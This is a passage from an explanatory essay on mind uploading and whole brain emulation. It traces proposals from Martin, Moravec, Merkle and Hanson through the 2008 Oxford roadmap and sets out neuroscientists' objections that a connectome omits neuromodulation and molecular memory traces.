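# Mind uploading and neuroscience: why the idea stayed on the fringe and how its standing has changed

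## What mind uploading means and how it was first proposed

Mind uploading is the proposal to copy a particular person's mind into a computer, usually by scanning the brain in fine detail and then running a model of it. Nobody has done it. Most advocates want it as a way to outlive the body, though a few are more interested in what a society of such copies would look like. Serious proposals date from the early 1970s, and for most of the time since, the idea has been at the edge of neuroscience or outside it.

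The technical part of the plan is called whole brain emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes it as one-to-one modelling of the function of an entire brain, in which machines scan the brain, decode its circuits and generate a program whose workings correspond to those of the original. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail, such as whole cells, synapses or molecules, whereas a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs. A chatbot trained on someone's letters may simulate their conversation quite well without emulating anything in their brain. An emulation also doesn't have to copy a particular person. Researchers might piece together a model of a typical human brain from many donors, which would be an emulation but not an upload of anyone.

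In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes two ways to upload a mind. One gradually replaces parts of the brain until nothing biological remains. The other scans the brain and loads the result into a computer. Both go back to the earliest proposals, and they require very different technology.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell. A typical one has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that collect signals, and a long thin fibre, the axon, that carries the cell's electrical pulses to other cells. Where an axon meets another neuron there is usually a synapse, a junction where an arriving pulse releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength and change with experience, which is why neuroscientists look for memory there first. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and over 100 trillion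 synapses. The early proposals used rougher figures, from 40 billion to 100 billion neurons.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, and connectomics is the field that makes such maps. Researchers first fix the tissue with chemicals that lock it in place before it can decay, and darken the cell membranes with a heavy-metal stain such as osmium tetroxide. They then cut the tissue into slices thinner than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre and image every slice with an electron microscope, because the finest nerve fibres are about as thin as the slices and a light microscope cannot resolve them properly. Software stacks the images and traces the outline of each neuron from one slice to the next. Finally, people proofread the tracing, repairing places where the software split one neuron in two or merged two neighbours. This step can take longer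 than all the others, because a single break near the root of an axon detaches every synapse beyond it.

The finished map shows which cell connects to which and roughly how large each synapse is. It does not show the brain's activity, and the main scientific dispute about uploading is over how much of that activity researchers could work out from the map.

### Fiction, then a medical journal

The idea of mind uploading first appeared in science fiction. In John Scott Campbell's story *The Infinite Brain* (1930), an inventor reproduces his own brain as a machine. But almost all the early stories assumed that someone would have to house the physical brain, Pohl and Moravec (1993) write in *Souls in Silicon*, an article for the popular magazine *Omni*. They recall Neil Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" (1931), in which aliens find a professor's frozen corpse in orbit after 40 million years and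 put his brain in a robot. Computers later let writers imagine storing a mind without the brain, as in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), where a city's computers store its citizens between lives.

George Martin, a researcher on ageing, seems to have been the first person to propose mind uploading outside fiction. He had been a full professor of pathology at the University of Washington since 1968, according to his curriculum vitae (2019). In 1971 he published "Brief proposal on immortality: an interim solution" in *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine*. The futurist blogger Giulio Prisco quotes the key passage in *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (2010). Martin assumed that neurobiology and bioengineering would one day make it possible to read out the information in "cryobiologically preserved brains" and transfer it to computers that worked far faster than neurons.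 People transferred this way would join a family of "post-somatic" hybrids and speed up cultural evolution.

Martin called this ultimate solution pure science fiction. The interim solution of his title was to keep brains frozen until then. He wrote that the case for this rested largely on faith that science would keep growing and that humanity would not destroy itself first. Cryonics, the storage of the dead at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later, was only a few years old. Martin's version gave up on revival and aimed only to preserve the information in the brain. He did not say what an instrument would have to measure to read that information out, or how finely. But as a comment beneath Prisco's post points out, Clarke had not tried to go into details at all, and Martin's wording is closer to modern proposals.

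### Moravec's surgeon

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea more detail in his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He wrote mainly about the lack of computing power. He was trying to make a vehicle steer itself by television camera, and the program needed several minutes to process each picture. He expected machines to match people soon and then surpass them, and only near the end did he suggest a way to keep up, "for the egomaniacs among us".

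In an essay's proposed procedure for mind uploading, the patient lies awake with the skull open, next to a computer with no program yet. A surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about 100 neurons without damaging it, writes a program that behaves as the clump does, and wires the program to the clump's edges so that both receive the same inputs. Tiny relays let the patient switch between tissue and program by pressing a button. If switching makes no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next. At the end, the whole mind is running in the computer and the patient has never lost consciousness. The essay's estimate of 40 billion neurons in the human nervous system implies 400 million clumps, so at one clump a second the operation would last more than twelve years.

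The scenario became famous through Moravec's book *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). In *After Life*, an adaptation of the book, Moravec (1989) has the surgeon work through the brain in layers. A robot hand covered in microscopic machinery rests on the brain's surface, maps the chemistry of the top few millimetres by magnetic resonance and picks up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon adjusts the program until its signals match those of the tissue, and the patient tests it with the button. The hand then removes the redundant cells and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper. Later retellings usually go neuron by neuron. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a 2023 psychology study, gave its participants a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's nerve cells one at a time. It calls this a Moravec transfer but notes that this version comes from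 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The operation is gradual to address the worry about whether the patient survives it. No copy wakes up beside an original during the operation, so the patient can never say "that one isn't me". Moravec then largely undermines this reassurance by pointing out that the finished program can run on several machines at once, producing two or more versions of the same person.

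Moravec's confidence about timing came from his estimates of computing power. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each refreshed ten times a second, and computer-vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to calculate one such value. That makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second for a human mind. His estimate was for a simulation, a program that does the retina's job as efficiently as programmers knew how. Copying the retina cell by cell could take far more computation. In 1978 he had predicted human-equivalent hardware within ten years at the price of a medium-large computer, but in 1989 he predicted it in a little over twenty years, on a supercomputer. Supercomputers did pass 10 trillion operations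 a second in the early 2000s, but nothing like the surgeon's hand exists.

### Merkle's estimate

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, focused on dead tissue. His 1989 technical report for Xerox, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, argues that cheaper computing, automated image analysis and better microscopes, perhaps with better stains, would soon let researchers reconstruct far larger pieces of nervous system than before. He wrote that a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away".

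This was a bold claim in 1989. By then researchers had reconstructed structures of up to hundreds of neurons from images of slices, and the outstanding success was the roundworm, which has 959 cells. Merkle counts 338 of them in the nervous system; the usual figure now is 302 neurons. People had analysed all of these images by eye, typically tracing outlines on a digitising pad while a computer kept track of the data. No one had yet reconstructed neural tissue fully automatically. The closest anyone had come was a bed of capillaries, whose hollow channels are easy for software to detect.

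Merkle argued that each obstacle was shrinking at a predictable rate. He expected computing to become at least 100 times cheaper every decade. Microscopists had begun to tilt a slice under the electron beam, photograph it from many angles and compute its interior, much as a hospital CT scanner does. That would allow slices one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick, ten times thicker than usual, which would be sturdier and fewer. A human brain would still require some 14 million slices of one square centimetre each.

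Storage looked manageable as well. The raw three-dimensional image of a brain would fill about 10^22 bits, too much to store within the ten to twenty years Merkle was planning for. He proposed analysing the pictures as they came off the microscope and keeping only a "stick figure" of each neuron, with its branches, type and synapses. At 100 bits for each of 10^15 synapses, the total falls to 10^17 bits, which would fit on optical tape already on sale for under $100 million. He thought the whole project should cost less than a billion dollars within one to two decades, and compared it with the Moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome. By 2009, when the twenty years ended, no human connectome had been produced.

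Merkle recognized that tracing was the weakest step. He argued that a computer could learn to do it because people already do, but conceded that this shows only that success will come eventually, whether in a few years or a few centuries. Part of the trouble, he suggested, was that chemists had developed stains for people, who cope well with clutter and like detail. One laboratory had accidentally produced a zebrafish sample with everything between the cells a uniform black and nothing visible inside them. A human anatomist would have thrown it out, but it was just what simple software needed, and nobody could repeat the accident.

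The report contains little about how a cell's structure determines its behaviour. Merkle accepted that a model would need the electrical properties of membranes and synapses, and he expected stains for specific molecules to supply much of this information. He left the subject for another paper because covering it would have doubled the report's length. The motives given in the introduction are curiosity about nervous systems, the treatment of brain disease, and the hope that studying natural intelligence would help artificial intelligence research progress again, and none of them involves copying a person.

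### The move to *Extropy*

A biomedical journal, a university press and a corporate laboratory had published the earlier proposals. In the early 1990s the discussion moved to *Extropy*, the magazine of the Extropy Institute, a group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including death. *Extropy n.2* (1993) included Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" alongside articles on electronic cash, nanocomputers and "technological self-transformation", the last by the magazine's editor, Max More. Filiss's *Uploading*, an anarchist critique, cites four *Extropy* essays from 1992 to 1994.

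One of the four was Merkle's "Uploading Consciousness" (1993), which was four pages long, whereas the Xerox report had cited more than 360 references. Its title put the person at the centre. The abstract of Merkle's later essay *Uploading* (2013), published in an anthology of transhumanist writing, consists of two premises: the brain is a material object, and the laws of physics describe how material objects behave. Few scientists would dispute either, but the argument for uploading also needs a third premise, that a computer can model those laws closely enough, for that much matter, at a price someone will pay.

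The other essay that lasted was *If Uploads Come First* by Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University. Hanson (1994) asks what would happen if uploading arrived before human-level artificial intelligence. His procedure is the plainest of the early ones. Researchers would first learn to model some small unit of the brain, such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, well enough to predict how its state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and build the full model in a computer. The original brain may well not survive. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know the language it was written in. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, later developed much the same procedure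 into a technical roadmap at Oxford.

Hanson argued that good enough unit models must exist, because ordinary physics is local and finite and brains tolerate small disturbances. He granted that finding them might be hard. He also granted that people would doubt whether an upload feels anything, but his argument did not depend on the answer. For his purposes, an upload only had to act like the original so that it could do the original's job.

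Most of the essay is about economics. Uploads can copy themselves as fast as factories can make hardware, and each copy is already trained. Suppose a contract lawyer agrees to a copy whenever the copy's wages would make its life worth living. She, or a few others who think like her, will keep making copies until contract lawyers' wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept. Copies of one person may then make up a large share of the profession. Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, and concluded that people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to try to hold them back.

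## The case that uploading is an engineering problem

The strongest case for uploading is that it is a very large engineering project that needs better microscopes, software and computers but no new physics. The main source for this case is the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom turned Hanson's procedure into a plan with requirements, milestones and cost estimates. The roadmap is now a historical document, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) has since reassessed the technology. The report keeps the roadmap's central definition, though, and advocates still have to defend the roadmap's premises.

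### The Oxford workshop

The roadmap came out of a workshop hosted by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including Hanson and Merkle. John Fiala had worked on tracing neurons through stacks of electron-microscope images. Bruce McCormick had developed a microscope at Texas A&M University that photographs tissue while a diamond knife slices it, and Kenneth Hayworth had suggested keeping a sliced brain permanently so that researchers could scan it again. Robert Freitas worked on medical nanotechnology, and Randal Koene on software that grows virtual neurons for testing reconstruction methods. Toby Ord, Nick Shackel and Rebecca Roache were philosophers. The others were Todd Huffman, Eugene Leitl and Peter Passaro. Several of the thirteen had already published proposals for uploading, so the group was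 not a representative sample of neuroscientific opinion. When the roadmap appeared, Hanson called it "a major milestone" on his blog, Overcoming Bias, because he thought uploading was the most likely route to artificial intelligence.

Although philosophers attended, the workshop left out theory of mind, personal identity, ethics, and social and economic consequences, because the organisers thought such debates would go better once people understood the brain better. This also limits what the roadmap tries to show. Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of success criteria, starting with an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan. Next comes a model with generic brain activity such as sleep or waking, then one that behaves and learns as a typical human does, and then one that resembles a particular person's brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. For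 completeness, they also list filling the person's social role, being conscious, and being the same person, but they set these three aside as poorly understood and hard to test. The engineering case therefore stops at the individual brain and does not cover the last criterion, which someone who wants to outlive their body would need.

### What counts as an emulation

Computer scientists speak of emulation when one machine reproduces another's low-level operations in software, as when a laptop runs games written for an old console. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the word for brains and give it a formal definition. Take any system with a state x(t), which for a brain might be every membrane voltage and synaptic strength at moment t. An update rule f turns the current state and the inputs I into the next state, and an output rule g turns the state into outputs O, such as movements:

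x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the system if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. A simulation is also an emulation if F is equivalent to the system's update rule f under a one-to-one mapping of states.

The mapping lets the model store its state in a different form. For example, one clock might count minutes since midnight while another keeps hours and minutes separately. Each state of the first clock corresponds to exactly one state of the second, and a tick moves both to corresponding states, so either clock emulates the other. A model that only simulates may get its outputs right because someone tuned G to fit them, and it can fail on inputs that nobody tuned it for.

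Chaotic systems are a problem for this definition, because a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the two futures have nothing in common. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. By the strict definition, no model can simulate such a system for long, let alone emulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that people think coherently even though their brains are noisy. They therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation will drift from the original, but it will keep doing things the original might have done. If the noise turns out to be useful to the brain, a random number generator can supply it.

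This seems a fair standard, since a person's own brain would probably not do the same thing twice if it could live the same day again. But modelling error differs from noise, which is random and tends to average out. A mistaken model of a cell type shifts every cell of that type the same way each time, so errors that look negligible at any one moment could still add up to brain activity that the original would never have produced.

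### The premises

The argument begins with the claim that a computer can in principle calculate whatever a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom base this claim on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a physical process can. They consider two ways the claim might fail. Brains might exploit the unlimited precision of continuous quantities, but neurons are too noisy for that. Each extra bit in a stored number halves the rounding error, so a digital model's error soon becomes smaller than the noise. Brains might also compute with quantum states, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed, but physicists' estimates suggest that such states would collapse about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons work. Few neuroscientists would dispute the claim, but it does not establish that the calculation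 would finish in a reasonable time.

A much riskier premise is what the roadmap calls scale separation, the idea that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail at which a model can ignore everything smaller and still behave correctly. Computers have such a level, since engineers can predict what a logic gate will do without tracking electrons. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies keep altering large ones. The evidence on brains was mixed in 2008. Experimenters had found that stimulating a single neuron could change an animal's decision, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. In favour of scale separation, the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich had devised a neuron model with two variables that needs about 13 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The standard equations for a neuron's ion channels need 1,200, and by his count they reproduce slightly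 fewer of the known firing behaviours. However, his comparison leaves out dendrites and synapses, where much of the complexity may be.

Fiala drew up a list of candidate levels during the workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. Each level from 5 to 9 tracks everything the previous level does and adds finer detail. The table gives their estimates of what emulating a human brain would require at each level, along with two estimates of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to do it in real time. The first year is based on prices continuing to fall as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the second on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

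| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 0.00003 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
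| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063 or 2119 |
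| 10 | Single molecules | 3×10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | unknown | unknown | unknown |

In an informal poll, the participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything neurons compute. Finer levels need vastly more computing power but less understanding, because the behaviour of molecules is simpler to describe than the job of a brain region. At levels 4 to 6, a modeller has to know a good deal about neurons.

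The next premise is that researchers can scan a brain at the chosen level. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so the participants settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which divides a human brain into roughly 10^21 volume elements. Electron microscopes could already resolve that much detail in 2008, so Sandberg and Bostrom treated scanning as mostly a matter of scaling up. A thousand machines, each cutting ten times faster than existing ones, would need three and a half years to slice one brain. A thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each would then need almost four years to image the tenth of it that needed full resolution. Tracing was further behind. It took one to two hours per cubic micron by hand, and at that rate a whole brain would take more than 100 billion years of work.

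This kind of scan destroys the brain. The roadmap also covers Moravec's gradual replacement, but Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that it would come first. The machinery would have to read a living, changing brain while wiring itself into it, and anyone who could build that could also scan a brain by taking it apart. A preserved brain has no activity to record, but they think the upload would lose little besides its last memories. Some people whose brain activity stopped for a time after they nearly drowned in cold water have recovered with their identity intact. This is good evidence that the lasting part of a person is in the brain's structure, but weaker evidence that a microscope would capture the right structure, since those patients' brains still had every protein when activity resumed.

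Electron microscopes mainly show shapes. Some function can be inferred from shape. Synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side mostly excite the next cell, and those with a thin layer mostly inhibit it. But silent synapses, which lack a particular receptor, look just like working ones. Sandberg and Bostrom describe getting a model's parameters out of images as the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan.

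Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a level 5 emulation would need 10^22 operations a second, assuming 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step and 10,000 steps a second. (Their factors for level 4 multiply to 10^19, ten times the figure in their table, but they note that a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years.) They concluded that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million would bring the dates forward by about 11 years on the fast trend and 19 on the slow one. The slow trend has proved more accurate. It implied that a billion-dollar machine would reach 10^18 operations a second in 2023, whereas the fast trend implied 2008. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that cost about $600 million, was the first to reach that speed, in 2022. Zanichelli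 and colleagues find that memory and the links between processors now limit mammal-sized models more than speed does.

Sandberg and Bostrom presented these premises as untested assumptions. They adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule of "falsifiable design", which says that anyone describing a technology that does not exist yet should list the assumptions nobody has tested in a laboratory and design experiments to test them. Their list of main uncertainties begins with whether scale separation occurs, followed by which level is right and how much of a neuron's function researchers can deduce from a scan. They also list as assumptions that brain activity is computable, that scientists can understand the parts well enough to model them, that the model will run on a practical computer, and that it needs to include only the brain and some of the body.

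Sandberg and Bostrom also proposed modelling the same small circuit at several levels of detail to see where the results begin to differ. In another test, researchers would train an animal such as a snail or an insect, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation still responds as the animal had learned to. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. By 2025, models of worm and fly brains could reproduce particular behaviours, which falls well short of reproducing what an individual animal had learned.

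Scale separation is harder to refute than these tests suggest. If an emulation fails at level 5, defenders of the premise can say that the right level is 6, and then 7. The premise fails in practice only when the remaining levels take too much computation to run, so as computers get faster, its defenders can keep it after more failures.

### Why recording a life would not be enough

Some people have suggested recording everything a person sees, hears, says and does, and building a model that fits the record, instead of scanning the brain. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom reject this because a lifetime's recording would hold fewer than 2×10^14 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, each with its own strength.

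Those two numbers are fairly close, and by themselves they would leave up to two bits for each synapse. The larger gap comes from the wiring, because a model has to specify which of the 10^22 possible pairs among 10^11 neurons connect. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculates how much information that takes. Picking one partner out of 10^11 neurons requires log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so 10^14 connections require about 3.7×10^15 bits, at least 18 times as much as the recording holds.

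But this figure is for random wiring, and real wiring has regularities that lower it. Zador, a neuroscientist, calculated it to show that the human genome, which holds about a gigabyte at most, could not list the brain's connections. It must instead encode rules for growing them, and brain circuits do seem to reuse repeating modules. *Constructive connectomics*, a study of how growing axons find their targets, likewise argues that treating the connectome as a table of arbitrary connections allows for far too many possible brains and so overestimates the information needed. Nobody knows how far the wiring of an adult brain would compress after a lifetime of learning. If it compressed twentyfold, the recording could contain as many bits as the wiring, and the counting argument would no longer settle the question.

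A better objection is that most of the bits in hours of video describe whatever was in front of the camera. What the person said and did depends on their brain, but it makes up a small part of the file, and a great many different brains could have produced it. A chatbot trained on someone's letters or diary has the same problem. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that if it is asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Sandberg and Bostrom did see a use for life recordings in checking an emulation against the person's normal behaviour.

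### Copying the parts without understanding the whole

The most distinctive premise of the engineering case is that nobody needs to understand how the brain works as a whole. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a project needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If rhythms across many neurons turn out to bind separate perceptions into one, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if its builders don't know what they are for. In theory, the project could succeed without anyone learning how a brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that in practice researchers need some understanding to recognise which data matter and to tell whether a model is working.

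In 2011, Hanson explained the idea on the podcast *EconTalk*, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee attacked this premise in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. Lee argues that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both. The designers specified which details matter, so an emulator's author can safely ignore the rest. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so whoever models it has to guess what to leave out, and the small errors will grow into large ones, as in a weather forecast. A commenter on the post replied that the weather comparison is weaker than it seems, because a person deciding whether to upload would not mind if the copy chose a different breakfast three months later, as long as it was still recognisably them.

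Hanson answered in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that brains evolved to process signals, and that a signal processor works only if its signals are largely insulated from everything else going on in the material. Weather has no such function or insulation. Brains keep working after a knock on the head, and work tolerably well on drugs that interfere directly with the chemicals neurons use to communicate. At the time, about 200,000 people heard through artificial ears that leave out most of the biology of a real one. He concluded that an emulation needs only a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell.

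The insulation argument is strong because it gives a reason to expect scale separation in brains, which many natural systems lack. However, as in his 1994 essay, Hanson only needed the copy to do a person's job, and he would accept one equivalent to a human on mild drugs. Uploading has to preserve a particular person's memories and character, which may depend on details that make no difference to most jobs.

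Lee answered in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that finding the brain's important signals is itself a way of understanding the brain. Lee's example was the artificial ear, which engineers made by learning what an ear does and building a microphone that does it, not by scanning and copying an ear. The example does not refute Sandberg and Bostrom, who claim only that a copier can do without a theory of the whole brain. But it does show how much a copier must still learn about the parts. The copier needs to know which properties matter in every type of neuron, and there may be as many as 10,000 types, according to the roadmap. The roadmap also describes attempts to fit detailed models to recorded neurons. Quite different combinations of ion channels could produce the same firing, which suggests that a model need not get every channel right. But the combinations that worked lay in narrow,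 separate regions, so a rough guess would usually miss them.

Lee also pointed to proteins. Although biologists knew the sequences of amino acids and the chemistry that makes them fold, he expected that computers would probably not be able to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. Less than ten years later, in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. It learned from a large library of proteins whose shapes experimenters had already worked out, rather than simulating the chemistry of folding step by step. A similar program might one day predict how a neuron behaves from its structure, without anyone having a theory of the whole brain. Researchers would first need to measure both structure and behaviour in many neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues found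 in 2025 that data sets combining the two from the same animal were still exceptionally rare.

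## Why many neuroscientists say a scanned brain would not be enough

The shortage of such data is part of a broader complaint among neuroscientists that the structure of a dead brain reveals too little about how the living one worked. Two of them made this complaint to a wide audience in the autumn of 2015. That September, *The New York Times* ran a front-page article about Kim Suozzi, a terminally ill young woman who had chosen to have her brain frozen. Michael Hendricks, who studies roundworms at McGill University, replied in *MIT Technology Review* with "The False Science of Cryonics", much of which the blog post *Cryonics and connectomics* (2015) reprints. Biologists had mapped the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, 30 years earlier, but still could not simulate the animal from that map. Hendricks concluded that "brain activity cannot be inferred from synaptic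 neuroanatomy". He also wrote that people who profit from the hope of revival or simulation "deserve our anger and contempt".

Kenneth Hayworth, who had taken part in the Oxford workshop and by then ran the Brain Preservation Foundation, answered a day later. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, he agreed that nobody should pay $80,000 to freeze a brain without solid evidence that the procedure preserves at least the connectome, but he thought Hendricks had confused what biologists had not yet done with what they could never do. Hendricks replied in the comments that simulating the worm was possible in principle, but not from the connectome alone. His main objection was to companies selling a service based on technology that did not exist. He wrote that it was fine to talk about colonising Mars, but that anyone selling tickets in 2015 was a fraud.

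Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made a similar concession in his *New York Times* article "Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?" He saw no reason in principle why someone could not rebuild a working brain from detailed knowledge of its structure "someday, in the very far future". According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*, which quotes the article to rebut it, Miller suggested this could take thousands or even millions of years.

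The two best-known sceptics of 2015 objected to the timetable and to the idea that a wiring diagram would be enough. Far fewer scientists say that emulating a brain is impossible, and they make different arguments.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

An electron microscope shows where one neuron meets another, but how the receiving neuron responds depends largely on molecules that the microscope does not show. Ion channels are proteins that form pores in the cell membrane and let charged atoms through when open. The mix of channels determines how much input a neuron needs before it fires, and whether it then fires once, steadily or in bursts. Two cells with the same shape and the same connections can therefore respond differently to the same input. At the synapse, the effect of a pulse depends on receptors, the proteins that detect the chemical released there. A cell can add, remove or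 chemically modify receptors, changing the synapse's strength by an amount that may not be visible in its shape.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affect signalling too. Some clear used transmitter from the synapse, which limits how long each signal lasts, and others wrap axons in insulation that makes pulses travel faster. A synapse that has just fired several times may also be stronger or weaker for a while. Miller argued that a connectome might give each connection's average strength, while the actual strength keeps changing.

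Neuromodulators, which include dopamine, serotonin and a large family of small proteins called neuropeptides, can alter many of these properties at once. Many of them drift beyond the synapse and act over wider areas and longer times than ordinary transmitters do. They change a neuron's own properties and so change how it responds to ordinary transmitters, though *Neuromodulation and Individuality* explains that they often cannot make the neuron fire by themselves. Depending on the level of modulation, a large difference between two circuits may have no effect on behaviour, or a small one may have a large effect. An error in an emulation could therefore be harmless in one state of the brain and matter a great deal in another.

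Roundworms with the same wiring can behave differently depending on whether they are hungry. A well-fed worm that is too warm crawls towards cooler ground, but a starved one does not. *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity* reports that starved worms headed for cooler ground again when sensory neurons called AWC were silenced and neurons called AIA were activated. The worms' temperature-seeking circuit was still intact, but changes in the activity of AWC and AIA had masked its effect. A wiring diagram of a starved worm would include the circuit without showing that its effect was masked.

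Recordings alone can also be insufficient. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls working with Judith Eisen on a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Recordings from inside the cells fitted nine different wiring diagrams, and the two researchers found the right one only by killing individual neurons with light. Marder regards a wiring diagram as necessary for understanding a circuit. Together with the worm's hunger, her experience suggests that researchers need both the wiring diagram and recordings.

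Hayworth answers the missing-molecules objection by arguing that one person's scan doesn't have to reveal every property of their neurons and synapses. He expects decades of separate experiments to establish how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. The scan would then only have to show which types a particular brain contains and how they connect. For example, he argues that researchers know the cell types of the retina well enough to tell from electron microscope images alone whether an output cell responds to light or to darkness at the centre of its patch of the visual field.

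Robert McIntyre, who developed one of the leading methods of brain preservation, thought Hendricks and Hayworth meant different things by "connectome". He took Hendricks to mean a diagram of dots and lines, and Hayworth to mean everything an expert with complete knowledge of cell types could infer from detailed images. McIntyre agreed that the diagram would not be enough to simulate a worm, but asked what exactly would be missing from Hayworth's version.

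Hendricks had already offered a possible example of a memory that leaves no visible change in structure. When a worm learns to avoid a taste, a particular form of the insulin receptor moves to a set of synapses, and Hendricks did not think that any cell or synapse had to change shape. He added that nobody had checked with an electron microscope. One test would be to scan trained and untrained worms and see whether a person or program that has never seen the animals can tell the scans apart. If not, a standard scan would miss at least that kind of memory, however much anyone knew about worms in general. Hendricks wrote that engrams, the lasting physical traces of memories, are probably diverse and that many could be non-structural. In the original article, he had written that the chemical modifications, states of gene regulation and positions of molecules in a living brain are "the very things"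 that engrams are made of. The MIT Media Lab raised the same doubt about preserved molecules in 2018, when it distanced itself from the company Nectome.

Brain scans miss molecules because of the limits of today's microscopes, and biologists are working on this. They have recently mapped the worm's neuropeptide network, and *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (2026) analyses it alongside the wiring. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, researchers worked out the circuit that controls part of a fly's metamorphosis without a wiring diagram, by following three hormones and neuropeptides from one group of cells to the next. Expansion microscopy may do more for larger brains. It embeds tissue in a gel that swells, which makes synapses visible under an ordinary light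 microscope, and it can also label chosen proteins. However, brains use hundreds of modulatory signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors for tracking them in living animals exist for only a small fraction. Most models of brains also leave modulation out.

### Whether synapses store memories

To decide what to scan, an uploading project needs to know what memories are made of. The introduction to *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016), a collection of short articles, describes a "clear consensus" that the engram, the physical trace of a memory, is stored in particular groups of synapses that learning activates or creates. Three years later, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) wrote in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that neuroscience still had no conclusive proof that memories reside at synapses at all.

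They did not dispute that most of the evidence favours synapses. Drugs and genetic changes that stop synapses from strengthening usually prevent learning. In one experiment, researchers used light to weaken the synapses that held one of two fear memories in a mouse's amygdala, a region involved in fear. The mouse lost that memory and kept the other, even though the two shared many neurons. In the 2016 collection, Tobias Bonhoeffer describes how mice that learn a movement grow new dendritic spines, the tiny knobs that carry most excitatory synapses. Different tasks produce different sets of spines. Mice that relearn a task do so faster and without growing new spines, as though the old ones had kept the skill.

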